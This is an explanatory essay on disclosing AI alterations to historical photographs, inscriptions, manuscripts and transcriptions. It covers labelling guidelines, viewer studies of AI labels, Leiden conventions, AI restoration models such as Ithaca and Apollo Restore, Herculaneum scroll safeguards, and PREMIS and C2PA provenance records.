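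Family historians have written rules for this problem. The Coalition for Responsible AI in Genealogy's *Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Genealogy* (2026) include a position statement dated 5 November 2025, *Protecting Trust in Historical Images*. It covers pictures of dead people, historical photographs and images of records, and has three guidelines:

- Always label. The picture should have a visible label, readable by people, stating that someone modified or generated it.
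- Always cite. The citation should at least name the original source and note the modification. A fuller one also records the process and the specific edits.
- Use as illustration, not evidence. Nobody should use the picture to prove identity, time or place.

Seven genealogical societies and professional bodies have endorsed the coalition's general principles, but their endorsement does not extend to this statement.

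The Quantum Record's *Genealogists Warn that AI Image Generators Threaten Historical Records* reproduces a family portrait from Mark Thompson, one of the statement's authors. In the AI version, Margaret Thompson's mouth and nose have changed, one ear is distorted, and her brooch has disappeared. A brooch can matter to a genealogist because it may have been a gift or an heirloom, and a relative who owns it today could use it to help identify the woman wearing it.

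The coalition hopes that researchers will be able to "see what changed at a glance", but the label required by its first guideline states only that the picture has changed. A fuller citation could list only the edits the user knows about, and someone who asked a tool to sharpen a face has no reason to check the dress. The missing brooch would be hard to mark even with hatching, which restorers use to mark what they add. A viewer who has never seen the original won't know that a brooch is missing. Only a comparison with the source will reveal the loss, either side by side or through an outline that software draws around the changed area.

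The third guideline is the safest of the three because it works even if the label is vague. Researchers also lose little by following it if they can find the original and use that as evidence instead.

### Historical pictures in a technical paper

A preprint from November 2026 shows how much a carefully worded disclosure can tell readers about AI alterations. *Hölder Dither* (Akleman, 2026) presents a method for turning pictures into patterns of lines and dots, and illustrates the history of such patterns with early photographs and prints. A closing section on AI use discloses that five of the historical photographs are AI-assisted reconstructions. They include two from Henry Fox Talbot's book *The Pencil of Nature* (1844–1846) and *A Scene in Shantytown*, a famous early newspaper photograph from 1880. The AI reduced visible deterioration, rebuilt some lettering, and added or strengthened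 the printing patterns.

The captions also describe the pictures as AI-assisted reconstructions and call the printing patterns illustrative, so readers learn this before they reach the end. The caption to the Talbot pictures adds that the original prints, pasted into Talbot's book, had no such patterns. The patterns are the paper's subject, so without these captions someone studying how newspapers first printed photographs might measure dots that an AI drew in 2026.

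The paper treats details of a Dürer drawing, a Leonardo drawing and a Rembrandt etching the same way. Akleman warns that the AI may have "modified, removed, or introduced individual strokes" and so doesn't use these pictures to analyse the artists' lines. The warning is frank and useful, but readers can't tell from it which strokes are new.

The layout of the captions also makes it easy to separate an altered picture from the notice about AI. The Rembrandt's own line gives the artist, title, date, medium and museum, as a catalogue would, while the notice is in the longer caption for all three pictures. Akleman's closing section explains that the medium given is that of the original work. A lecturer who copies the etching and its line onto a slide will credit an AI-altered picture to Rembrandt and the Norton Simon Museum. Putting "AI-altered detail" in that line would have reduced the risk.

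### When every pixel changes

Hatching works because a fill has an edge between old paint and new. Colourising and upscaling change the whole portrait, so an outline of the changed area would run around the frame and carry no more information than a label for the whole image.

When a colouriser preserves brightness, each pixel combines a recorded tone with an invented hue, so the genuine and added parts occupy the same spot and are hard to tell apart. Displaying the grey version beside the coloured one separates them well, and the two stay together when reposted if they are in one file. For an enlargement, the archive can show the old pixels at the same size beside the new ones, so that viewers see how little detail the tool started with.

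Colourisers could also borrow from chromatic abstraction and leave areas grey where they have no evidence. In a portrait of a soldier and his wife, the regimental uniform could be khaki and her dress grey. The grey would mark the areas without evidence and, being part of the picture, would survive cropping, shrinking and colour printing. Viewers might think the dress really was grey, so the first pictures of this kind would need an explanation. A person would also have to decide which colours the evidence supports.

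Film with computed frames is easier to mark because each frame is either photographed or computed. A program could put a small dot in the corner of every computed frame. At normal speed the dot would be a faint flicker, and a viewer who paused the film could tell whether that frame was on the original reel. Sharpening or colouring the photographed frames would make marking harder again, because those frames would then mix photographed and computed content.

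### How viewers respond to labels

Even a well-placed label is useless if nobody notices it. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (2025), Adena, Alabrese and colleagues gave 2,870 British adults the same news article about protests in California. Some saw the news agency's photograph, with or without its credit line. Others saw a closely matched AI image, with or without a line beneath it naming the generator. Afterwards the researchers asked everyone whether the picture was AI-generated.

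When the AI image had no label, 45.8 percent of participants who saw it said it was AI. With the label, the figure rose to only 51.6 percent, although readers had spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average. Crediting the genuine photograph also made little difference, as 47.2 percent took it for AI without the credit and 42.9 percent with it. One participant noticed the AI label but concluded that AI had written the whole article. Participants were asked after they had finished reading, so some may have seen the label and forgotten it, but the result is discouraging either way for an archive that relies on captions.

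A label close to a face gets more attention. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 30 people looking at real and AI-generated faces. Some faces had no label, and others were labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", sometimes falsely. People looked at labelled faces in more and shorter glances, but not for longer in total. So the label affected how they explored the picture, and its position will affect what they look at. Brain responses did not clearly differ between real and generated faces, which suggests that viewers have little to help them notice when a label is wrong.

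People who notice a label may still misunderstand it. The label describes how the picture was made, but viewers often treat it as a judgment on whether the accompanying claim is true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 social-media posts each. The posts combined true and false claims with human-made and AI-generated pictures, six of each combination. One group saw no labels, and another saw correct labels on all the AI pictures. In a third group, one in three posts had the wrong labelling.

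People correctly rejected false claims illustrated with AI pictures 84.9 percent of the time when the pictures were labeled and 82.1 percent when they weren't. But people in the groups with labels were also less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI pictures, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels. They also continued to rely on labels when some were wrong.

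Other experiments have measured how labels affect unlabelled pictures. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half with genuine photographs and half with AI-made or AI-altered ones. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI pictures carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened, on a scale converted to run from 0 to 1. Both labels lowered the rating of the labelled pictures by about 0.09, or 0.27 standard deviations. Ratings of the unlabelled pictures rose by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations.

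The rise was about a fifth as large as the fall, but most feeds have far more unlabelled pictures than labelled ones. Some of the extra trust was deserved, since the increase was clearest for genuine photographs and not statistically significant for unlabelled AI pictures alone. The study was too small to settle whether the increase differed between the two kinds of picture. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same general pattern from two larger experiments with 11,044 people, who found unlabelled pictures more authentic when only some pictures had labels.

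All these experiments used news, social-media posts or modern faces, so the effects may differ for a portrait from 1910. But archives are likely to create the same conditions. Suppose an archive begins labelling its newly colourised pictures in 2026 but leaves several hundred older colourised ones unlabelled. A visitor who sees the labels could reasonably assume that the unlabelled pictures are unaltered. The archive could prevent this by labelling every picture, using "unaltered scan" for those no one has changed. Pawelczyk and colleagues likewise suggest testing a "human-made" label, because in an earlier study of fact-checks a "verified" label removed the undeserved trust in unmarked items.

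More detailed marks seem to help those who read them. Of the 15 viewers who tried LeeYouk's feed, 14 said its information helped them decide how far to trust a picture. One viewer was surprised to learn that AI could alter details in a real photograph. These are the opinions of a small group who explored the disclosures on request, and ordinary visitors may never open them.

### Do visible marks spoil the picture?

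A family that wants its grandmother's face restored will not want a thick line around her eye to show what was added. Publishers also have reasons to avoid marks. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on labelling under EU law, cites studies in which people engaged less with posts that carried AI labels, and notes that this could discourage disclosure. Adena and colleagues, however, found no average reduction in newsletter sign-ups.

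Restorers take the complaint seriously. In *La reintegrazione pittorica dalla teoria al metodo* (2024), Sechi, a conservator at Italy's central restoration institute, points out that everything people receive from a work depends on how they read it, and that retouching directly affects that reading. Brandi's rule about viewing distance addresses the complaint, because hatching blends into the picture from across the room but is recognizable up close.

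On a phone, zooming in can replace stepping closer. A typical screen is about 70 millimetres wide and 1,080 pixels across, so each pixel is about 0.065 millimetres wide. At 30 centimetres, the eye can distinguish details about 0.09 millimetres wide. If the archive hatches the new eye with lines one pixel wide, they will blend when the whole portrait fills the screen. When the viewer zooms in until each file pixel is three screen pixels wide, the lines will be about 0.19 millimetres wide and easy to see.

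This works only with the full-size file. When a website shrinks the portrait from 2,000 pixels wide to 400, it blends five columns of pixels into one and nearly wipes out the hatching, and zooming in can't bring it back. Compression can do similar damage. Lines about five pixels wide would be more likely to survive, but in the full-size portrait they would measure about 0.17 millimetres on the same phone before anyone zoomed in, and the viewer would already see stripes across the eye. An archive doesn't know how small its picture will become, whereas Brandi could rely on a painting staying the same size.

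LeeYouk's prototype takes the opposite approach to hatching. Viewers can choose a mode that blurs the AI-altered regions and covers them with a note about the technique or purpose. They can then reveal individual regions. Sharing sends the blurred version by default. This makes the mark hard to miss, but it also hides the restorer's work. LeeYouk acknowledges that people can still remove or bypass the disclosure.

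If people will use a picture as evidence, the archive could avoid the problem by filling the damaged area with flat grey, in the spirit of the Cimabue repair. A grey patch stays visible through cropping, reposting, shrinking and printing, and viewers won't mistake it for the original eye. The family may still prefer the rebuilt face for the living-room wall, and a note on the back of the frame can identify the new eye.

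## Restored words in damaged documents

Editors of ancient texts can mark their additions more durably than picture restorers can. The square brackets around restored words are ordinary characters, so they stay in place when someone pastes the text into an email, whereas shrinking an image of a portrait may erase the hatching that marks a rebuilt eye. Editors once used whatever marks they liked, but in 1931 a meeting of classical scholars at Leiden, in the Netherlands, agreed on a common set, now called the Leiden Conventions. Editors of inscriptions and papyri still use them, with small variations.

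### The Leiden Conventions

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| [abc] | The letters are lost and the editor has restored them |
| ạ | The letter is damaged, and only the context settles what it is |
| [...] | Three letters are lost and the editor has not restored them |
| [ ] | An unknown number of letters are lost |
| ⟦abc⟧ | Someone erased these letters, but the editor can still recover them |
| a(bc) | The editor has written out an abbreviation |
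| ⟨abc⟩ | The writer left these letters out by mistake and the editor has added them |

A line from a gravestone of the second or third century, found at Carevi Kuli in what is now North Macedonia, shows how the marks work. Greek stonecutters usually carved capitals without accents or spaces, so the surviving letters would look roughly like this, with a dot for each lost letter:

ΤΩΓΛΥΚΥΤΑΤΩ....ΩΡΩΜΑΝΩ

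The editor divides the words and adds accents:

τῷ γλυκυτάτῳ [....]ῳ Ῥωμανῷ

This means "to the sweetest ... Romanos". The endings show that the missing word is a noun in the same grammatical case, and its last letter, an omega, survives. "Child" (*teknō*) needs four letters before the omega, "son" (*huiō*) needs two and "brother" (*adelphō*) needs five. If the gap has room for four, the editor prints:

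τῷ γλυκυτάτῳ [τέκν]ῳ Ῥωμανῷ

A reader who doubts "child" can remove the four bracketed letters to see what the stone preserves. If the gap might hold five letters, the reader can try "brother". If a chip had damaged one letter of the name, the editor would have put a dot under that letter.

The editor also added the accents, the word divisions and the capital letter in the name, but the system doesn't mark these additions. Brackets don't show how sure the editor was, so a stock phrase that any specialist would restore looks the same as a bold guess. Editors give their reasons and the rival readings in notes below the text, called the apparatus.

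### Models that propose missing text

*Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's Ithaca, the best-known early model for this work, trained on 78,608 Greek inscriptions. A historian enters the surviving text with a dash for each missing letter, and Ithaca returns 20 possible restorations ranked by probability. To test it, the researchers hid between one and ten letters of undamaged text, so they knew the right answers. Two historians who could search the training texts for parallels restored 25 percent of the gaps correctly. Ithaca's first suggestion was right 62 percent of the time. When the historians chose from Ithaca's list, they were right 72 percent of the time, probably because they could recognise when a lower-ranked suggestion fitted better.

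Its Latin successor, Aeneas, followed in *Nature* in July 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025), the model learned from more than 176,000 inscriptions and retrieves similar texts for the historian to compare. It uses photographs only to work out which Roman province an inscription came from. Its restorations depend on the text alone, so someone still has to check whether a proposed letter matches the broken stroke at the edge of a gap.

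Twenty-three historians tried Aeneas on 60 inscriptions. *AI for the ancient world* (Evans, 2025) notes that they ranged from master's students to professors and worked under a time limit. Without Aeneas, they got 39 percent of characters wrong, according to ZME Science's *Google's DeepMind builds AI that helps archaeologists piece together Roman writings*. They did best when Aeneas gave them both similar texts and suggested restorations.

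Apollo Restore, a model from September 2026, can restore Greek text without a count of the missing letters. In *Apollo Restore*, McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues (2026) point out that this number is often impossible to estimate on papyrus, where a scribe could squeeze ten letters into the space of four. They trained the model on about 600 million words of Greek.

Published scores for these models vary widely with the test:

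| Model and test | First suggestion right | Right answer in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Ithaca, Greek inscriptions, gaps of 1–10 letters | 62% | 78% (top 20) |
| Aeneas, medieval documents, gap length known | 51% | 61% (top 10) |
| Aeneas, medieval documents, gap length unknown | 24% | 44% (top 10) |
| Apollo Restore, everyday papyri, gaps of 1–20 letters | 43% | 63% (top 20) |
| Apollo Restore, literary papyri, gaps of 1–20 letters | 18% | 33% (top 20) |
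| Apollo Restore, Greek inscriptions, gaps of 1–20 letters | 25% | 39% (top 20) |

Apollo Restore is the stronger model for restoring Greek texts, even though Ithaca's figures look better. Most gaps in the usual tests are only one to three letters long, and experts fill those without help, so McGovern and colleagues gave every gap length equal weight. When they tested Ithaca this way on inscriptions from a different collection, its first suggestion was right only 18 percent of the time. General-purpose models did worse than Apollo Restore, with Claude Opus 4.8 scoring 15 percent to Apollo Restore's 45 percent on 200 gaps in everyday papyri.

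In *Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models*, Zhang, Caraffa and colleagues (2026) used 1,184 medieval notarial documents from Bologna that had never been public, so no model could have memorised them. After further training on this material, the model Aeneas correctly restored 68 percent of gaps in the opening formulas, but only 41 percent in the notary's summary of the deal. Historians are likely to care more about the summary, because the opening formulas are similar in every deed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can help specialists restore these documents but can't fully automate the work.

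In a timed experiment with Apollo Restore, specialists using the tool saved an average of 1.3 minutes per text but were faster on only 11 of 20 texts. The larger benefit was that they missed fewer restorations. Of the three specialists who worked on the Romanos line, the two with the tool found "child", its first suggestion, and the one without it did not.

### Ranked lists and single answers

In one of Ithaca's examples, an Athenian inscription lacks six letters of a word. The model's first suggestion correctly completes the word as "alliance". Its lower-ranked suggestions include "assembly" and a word for a treaty between a state and a foreigner. All three fit the space and the political context, but each would give historians a different account of what Athens had decided. If a chatbot returned a smooth translation containing "alliance", readers would not see the other two options and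 would have no reason to suspect a gap.

A list of possible restorations shows readers that the text is uncertain, as distinguishability requires. The editor can compare the candidates with the stone, put one in brackets and record the others in the apparatus. Recording alternatives lets later researchers test them, as happened with a philosophical scroll from Herculaneum. In one damaged sentence about human nature, the scroll's editors considered "we are by nature base" and "to do as is in our nature". Apollo Restore's first suggestion was "we are by nature diverse", and its second matched one of the editors' readings. When McGovern and colleagues changed one earlier letter to an alternative from the editors' notes, the model's first suggestion became "to do as is in our nature", which they think the images of the papyrus support.

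Readers can misunderstand lists of suggestions too. For gaps of up to ten letters, Aeneas includes the right answer among its top 20 suggestions 73 percent of the time. Smithsonian Magazine's *Google Just Released an AI Tool That Helps Historians Fill in Missing Words* reported this as restoring inscriptions "with 73 percent accuracy". When the right answer is missing from the list, the top suggestions may look just as convincing.

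The ranking also reflects the model's training data. Apollo Restore, which was trained on many papyri, read one word in an inscription as "bedding" where it meant street paving. When its first suggestion for an everyday papyrus differed from the published restoration, specialists who didn't know which was which preferred the published one in 55 percent of cases, preferred the model's in 16 percent, and judged the two equally good in 21 percent.

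Training texts can also include earlier editors' guesses, which is a less visible problem. Ithaca's developers kept the restorations that editors had put in brackets, to have more text. McGovern and colleagues also filled gaps with editors' restorations before hiding new passages. An editor's guess from 1900 can therefore influence a model's suggestion in 2026, and a historian may mistake the agreement between them for independent support.

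Preparing the texts also removes the dots that editors put under doubtful letters, so the model treats those letters as certain. McGovern and colleagues tested treating them as missing instead. For everyday papyri, this lowered the accuracy of the model's first suggestion only slightly, from 38.0 to 35.8 percent.

### Transcription without visible errors

In most handwritten archival records, the ink survives but is hard to read, so a transcription should need very little restoration. Archives now use general-purpose language models to transcribe these records because the models have become very good at it. In *Unlocking the Archives* (2024), the Canadian historian Mark Humphries and colleagues tested several models on English documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The models got between 5.7 and 7 percent of characters wrong, already fewer than specialist handwriting software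 did. When Humphries tested Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, it got less than 2 percent wrong. Models released in 2026 probably do better still.

At a 1 percent error rate, a page of 1,500 characters has 15 wrong ones. How much harm they do depends on what they look like. Older recognition software matched shapes to letters, and its mistakes were usually obvious. It might merge two letters and turn "burned" into "bumed", which a reader would notice and could often correct. A language model produces likely text, so its mistakes tend to be real words in sentences that make sense.

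Suppose a parish clerk wrote that "Jhon Smyth" was "berried" in "Febuary", and a model transcribes these words as "John Smith", "buried" and "February". The page is easier to read, but genealogists lose the original spelling of the surname and linguists lose a clue to how the clerk pronounced "buried". Or suppose a treasurer listed payments of 3, 4 and 5 shillings and gave the total as 13. A model that corrects the total to 12 removes evidence of a mistake or a theft. The usual error rate counts that changed digit the same as a missing comma.

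Some silent changes are correct. In October 2025, Humphries tried an unreleased Google model on the account book of an eighteenth-century merchant in Albany, New York. One entry recorded a loaf of sugar with the figure 145, a price of 1 shilling and 4 pence, and a total of 19 shillings and 1 penny. The model transcribed 145 as "14 lb 5 oz". The arithmetic supports this reading, because 14 pounds 5 ounces at 16 pence a pound comes to 229 pence, or 19 shillings and 1 penny. But the merchant had not written "lb" or "oz". An editor would have put both in angle brackets, whereas the model added them as though they were on the page.

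Archivists can tell a model to keep the original spelling and mark every doubtful word. This probably helps, but a model can't mark a word as doubtful if it has already settled on the likely reading. Archivists can also run two unrelated models and check the places where they differ. That will catch many misread names, but not a change that both models make, such as "Smyth" to "Smith". Someone still needs to check names, dates and sums against the image. A smoothed transcription is fine for finding a document in a large collection, as long as the historian then quotes from the page.

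### Faded ink: measured and drawn

Before anyone can transcribe a faded page, the ink may need enhancement. Some methods make a recorded difference easier to see. In the simplest, software stretches the contrast. Suppose every tone on a scanned page lies between 120 and 170 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, with a faded stroke at 140 and the parchment around it at 150. Spreading the tones over the whole scale gives:

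new tone = (old tone − 120) × 255 / 50

The stroke moves to 102 and the parchment to 153, so the difference grows from 10 to 51. Stains get darker too, but no stroke appears where the scanner recorded no difference. Julia Craig-McFeely, who works on medieval music manuscripts, estimates that this adjustment is enough for about 75 percent of damaged sources. Photographs in ultraviolet or infrared light can record differences that ordinary cameras miss, but only with certain inks and kinds of damage.

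These methods still involve judgement. In *From Perfect to Preposterous*, Craig-McFeely advises restorers to process the whole page where possible, because selecting one area is already a decision about where the text is. She also advises showing ink selected by colour in bright green, so that nobody mistakes the result for the original. For one leaf, she used different colours to show how sure the editor was that each shape was a musical note. Craig-McFeely and Lock's *Digital Restoration Workbook* (2006), written for a training workshop, recommends saving each change as a layer that a later user can adjust or remove.

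Other methods involve drawing what was probably there. A printed facsimile of a music manuscript in Bologna includes edited images of pages where the ink had burned through the paper. Most of the editing covered damage with images of clean paper copied from elsewhere. In about a tenth of it, the editor decided from context which notes were missing and drew them in. Craig-McFeely calls such images "fakesimiles" and doesn't count them as restorations.

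Generative models can do this drawing automatically. In *Restoration of Archival Images Using Neural Networks*, Heil and Wahlberg propose a system for medieval Swedish manuscripts in which one network cleans a page and another damages it again. Training adjusts both networks so that the re-damaged page more closely matches the original. Their aim is to make pages easier for other software to process, and they warn that such methods always add information. If the crossbar of an "e" has faded completely, the cleaned page could show a crisp "e" or a crisp "c", and the second network could turn either one back into the same faded original. A transcriber working from the cleaned page would then see a clear letter and have no reason to put a dot under it.

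### Safeguards for the Herculaneum scrolls

The risk of invented letters is unusually high at Herculaneum, near Naples, where the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 carbonised a library of papyrus scrolls. Opening the scrolls can destroy them, so researchers read them from X-ray scans, in which the carbon ink looks almost the same as the carbonised papyrus. The texts recovered so far survive nowhere else, so researchers cannot check their readings against another copy.

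*Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus* (Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues, June 2026) reported the first complete reading of a scroll that is still rolled up. Software traced the papyrus surface through the scan and flattened it, and a neural network then estimated where there was ink. The network processes squares about 0.6 millimetres wide, usually too small to hold a whole letter. It was first trained on opened fragments whose ink shows in infrared photographs, and nobody trained it to recognise letters or words. It can therefore mistake a crack for ink, but it cannot use Greek to complete a word.

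Nine papyrologists transcribed the result. They accepted a reading only if it met three tests:

- the traced surface lay tightly on the papyrus in the scan
- the letter shapes stayed the same when the team repeated the processing
- other papyrologists endorsed the reading independently, or the group reached a consensus.

The editors put dots under uncertain letters and brackets around restored ones. They left about 33 of the roughly 860 square centimetres that carried writing undeciphered. The title on a second scroll names the author as Φι[λοδ]ήμου, "of Philodemus". The brackets show that the middle of his name is missing, although few people would doubt the restoration.

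The later training is the weakest point. After the first round, the team used selected predictions from the network as new training examples, and repeated this over five rounds. An expert chose the predictions cautiously, but a false stroke that passed the first check could teach the network to find more like it. Nobody knew where the ink was in the column kept out of training, so the researchers judged the improvement on it by eye.

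A third scroll provides better evidence. Its ink is directly visible in the newest scan as bright deposits on the papyrus, and these match the text an earlier model found in 2023. This strongly supports the method, but the same check isn't possible on the scroll that has been read completely, because its ink is harder to see.

Two teams made different kinds of guesses about the completely read scroll. Angelotti and colleagues trained a network to locate ink in the scan without using any information about Greek. McGovern and colleagues used Apollo Restore, a model trained on Greek text that came from a separate project, led by the Austrian Academy of Sciences. They gave it the papyrologists' published transcription, not the scan, and it suggested words for the gaps. A single model that went from the scan to a finished translation might be quicker, but nobody could tell which of its words came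 from ink.

### What a machine edition must keep

A trustworthy machine edition needs an image beside the text, with each line linked to the part of the image it came from. The Vesuvius Challenge, the open competition behind the Herculaneum work, shows each scroll's readings with the ink predictions on its website. For an ordinary manuscript, the image should be the unaltered scan, with any enhanced version as an extra layer.

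The edition should also store the Leiden marks as data. EpiDoc, a format that many digital editors use, labels restored letters as "supplied" and doubtful ones as "unclear", so a website can show or hide the marks without losing them. The Leiden conventions have no sign for a restoration by an AI model. McGovern and colleagues recommend labelling such text as machine-proposed. The label should also include the model's version, since a later version may rank the same words differently.

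For each restoration, the edition should keep the rejected alternatives and some measure of confidence. A model's own probability is hard to interpret unless the editors have hidden intact words in similar documents and counted how often suggestions with that probability were right. If 90 percent were right for three-letter gaps and 20 percent for fifteen-letter gaps, readers would know to trust the shorter restorations more. The editor should leave a gap open when every candidate is weak.

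All of this has to stay with the text when it is copied, because readers will use single lines from the edition elsewhere. If someone copies the Romanos line, the website should include the brackets around the four missing letters by default.

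## Documentation and C2PA provenance records

Brackets around four restored letters show that an editor supplied them, and the editor's reasons are in the apparatus. Conservators keep the same kind of information about an object in a treatment report. Under AIC's 1994 guidelines, they should keep dated notes on their techniques and materials, the nature and extent of every alteration, and anything new they learned about the object. A full report also describes the object's condition before treatment and the reasons for treating it, and includes photographs from before and after.

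The report on a torn print might describe a 40-millimetre tear through the sitter's sleeve and record that the conservator closed it with Japanese paper and wheat-starch paste to stop it spreading. A conservator who reads the report fifty years later will know that a little water should loosen the repair.

### What an AI treatment report has to add

An archive that treats a scan with AI can use the same headings, but several of them need different entries.

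| Heading | Torn print | AI treatment of a scan |
|---|---|---|
| Condition before | Tears, stains, earlier repairs | The same, plus a checksum of the file the technician opened |
| Reason | To stop the tear spreading | The stated purpose, such as a colour version for an exhibition |
| Materials | Paper and paste | Model and exact version, settings, prompt, random seed |
| Extent | 40 millimetres of the sleeve | An outline of every area that differs from the master |
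| Result | Photographs after treatment | The chosen output and the rejected ones |
| Responsibility | The conservator | The technician and the person who reviewed the output |

The random seed is a number that fixes the noise a generative model starts from. With the same model, settings and seed, another technician can usually reproduce the picture exactly or very closely. That stops working when a company withdraws the model or changes it without notice, so the archive also has to keep the output. Yin and colleagues found that changing just one setting can make the result much worse, so the archive should record the settings as carefully as the model's name.

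People are most likely to leave out the rejected outputs. Suppose a technician runs a colouriser five times on the 1910 portrait. The sitter's eyes come out brown three times and blue twice, and the technician keeps a brown-eyed version because it looks natural. If the report contains only that version, a reader will assume that the model consistently produced brown eyes. The two blue-eyed versions show that its results varied and that the technician's taste determined the colour. Storing every reject would be expensive for a feature film, but a few small copies of a photograph, with their seeds, take up almost no space.

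### Recording how people read the evidence

A complete log of prompts and seeds would let someone reproduce an AI-colorized image of a green dress, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had evidence that the dress was green. Scholars who build computer models of ruined temples and lost streets faced this problem earlier, and in 2006 a group of them drew up the London Charter for computer-based visualisation of cultural heritage and revised it in 2009. Under the charter, a visualisation should be documented well enough for other people to understand and evaluate it, including how its makers got from their sources to the result. The charter uses the term "paradata" for this record of how people understood and interpreted the evidence.

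For a coloured picture of a soldier and his wife, the paradata might explain that the khaki follows a surviving tunic from the same regiment, and that the green of the dress is a guess. It might add that the colouriser considered grey and rejected it because the family disliked it. Software cannot supply this information, so somebody has to write it down while they still remember it.

### PREMIS

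Archives can already record much of the rest using a standard called PREMIS (Preservation Metadata: Implementation Strategies), a data dictionary that library organisations developed between 2003 and 2005. It links files to the events that affected them and to the people and programs responsible. For a colourised scan, the archive would enter a dated event, link it to the grey file as the source and the coloured file as the outcome, and list the colourising program and the technician as agents. A draft table in *TCR4CAP* (2026), published by FADGI, a group of US federal agencies that writes digitisation guidelines, shows how to enter a human reviewer as well.

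PREMIS entries normally stay in the archive's own systems. *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Murray and Sternfeld 2026) describes how this became a serious limitation in the 2010s, when collections began to circulate through social media and other websites. Copies lost their metadata, so the people who most needed the provenance records could not see them, even though the records were still accurate inside the archive. The archive's checksums could not verify a resized copy either, because resizing had changed its bits.

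### How a C2PA manifest works

The C2PA standard tries to attach a file's history to the file itself. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in February 2021 and published the first full version of the standard in January 2022. The current version is 2.4, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). C2PA is the organisation and Content Credentials is the public name for the records, but people often use the names interchangeably, according to IPTC's *C2PA FAQs*.

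A manifest has several layers:

- Assertions are statements about the file, for example that a certain program cropped it on 1 April.
- The hard binding is an assertion that contains a hash of the file's content. A hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can practically make a different file with the same value.
- The claim lists the assertions, each with its own hash.
- The signature is a number that the signing software computes from the claim with a secret key. Anyone can check it with a matching public key, which comes in a certificate that names the key's owner.

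If someone alters the picture, its hash no longer matches the hard binding. If they also change the hard binding to match, that assertion no longer matches the claim, and if they change the claim, the signature fails. They can replace the whole manifest, but they can't sign the new one with the archive's key. C2PA (2025) explains that the certificates are of the same general kind that secures websites because the standard's designers preferred established technology.

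Programs can embed a C2PA manifest in JPEG, TIFF, PDF and some other types of file, or store it separately. Version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, extended manifests to plain text, so an archive can now sign a transcription too.

Most of a file's history is in two kinds of assertion, actions and ingredients. Actions are what somebody did to the file, and the first is always "created" or "opened". Ingredients are the other files involved. A program that opens an existing picture lists it as the parent. It can also list the inputs to an AI model, including the prompt, any reference pictures, the seed and the settings. This covers the materials in the treatment report quite well. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) describes how to record these inputs, but it doesn't cover outputs the user rejected.

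Labels called digital source types separate scans from AI work. They come from a vocabulary that the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) maintains, and five of them matter most here:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| negativeFilm | A scan of a transparent negative |
| print | A scan of a print or another opaque original |
| humanEdits | Work by a person |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | An existing picture that generative AI corrected, enhanced or added to |
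| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | A picture that an AI model made entirely |

A colourised photograph clearly belongs in the fourth row, which covers altered pictures. But one of C2PA's sample manifests gives the fifth row's label to an AI enhancement of an existing picture. An archive that copied this sample would give a colourised photograph of a real street the same label as a generated picture of a street that never existed. Another sample in the same guide uses the fourth row's label for a photograph from which AI removed a tree.

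A manifest can also mark the altered area, as a rectangle, circle or polygon in a picture or as a stretch of time in a film. This is C2PA's closest equivalent to hatched retouching, although the viewer needs software to see it. C2PA recommends marking the area if the editing program can do so, but a manifest without it is still valid. The assertion for details of the AI model requires only the type of model, so a company could enter "diffusion" and leave out the name, the version and the degree of human oversight. An archive that wants a proper treatment report has to set stricter rules than the standard.

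### A glass negative from 1912

Suppose an archive holds a glass negative of a market street, with a crack across the sky. In March 2026 a technician scans it, repairs the crack by hand and has an AI model colour the result. A newspaper then crops the coloured version for an article. If everyone uses software that supports C2PA, the history builds up like this:

| Step | Signer | Main contents of the manifest |
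|---|---|---|
| Scan | Archive | "Created" on 3 March 2026; scanner software; label for a scanned negative; hash of the scan |
| Cleaning | Archive | "Opened", with the scan as parent; "edited" by a person; rectangle around the crack; new hash |
| Colouring | Archive | "Opened", with the cleaned file as parent; "edited" with the label for an AI-altered picture; model, prompt and seed; new hash |
| Crop | Newspaper | "Opened", with the coloured file as parent; "cropped"; hash of the published picture |

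Each program adds its manifest to the earlier ones, so the published picture carries all four. A reader can download it and upload it to a free verification site. The checking software then works through these steps:

1. It computes the hash of the cropped picture and compares it with the one in the newspaper's manifest.
2. It computes the hash of each assertion and compares it with the claim.
3. It checks the signature with the public key from the newspaper's certificate.
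4. It checks whether the certificate comes from an issuer on C2PA's Trust List, and whether it has expired or its issuer has revoked it.
5. It follows the ingredients back and checks the archive's three manifests in much the same way.

The reader learns that the picture began as a scanned negative and that AI added the colour. But the software cannot compute the hash of the scan, because the reader has only the crop. The software can confirm that the archive signed a statement about a scan with a certain hash, but not what that scan looked like. A manifest may include a thumbnail of the earlier version, which helps, but it would be better for the archive to publish the scan at a permanent address. The reader could then download it, check its hash against the first manifest and see the street without the added colour.

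The crop also changes where the mark around the crack belongs. Suppose the coloured file is 6,000 pixels wide and the repaired patch begins 2,400 pixels from the left, or 40 percent of the way across. The newspaper keeps the pixel columns from 1,500 to 4,500, so the patch now begins at pixel 900 of 3,000, or 30 percent. Software that applied the old 40 percent to the new picture would put the mark 300 pixels too far right. C2PA suggests percentages because they stay correct when a picture is resized, but cropping changes them. The software can work out the new position only if the newspaper's program recorded where it cut.

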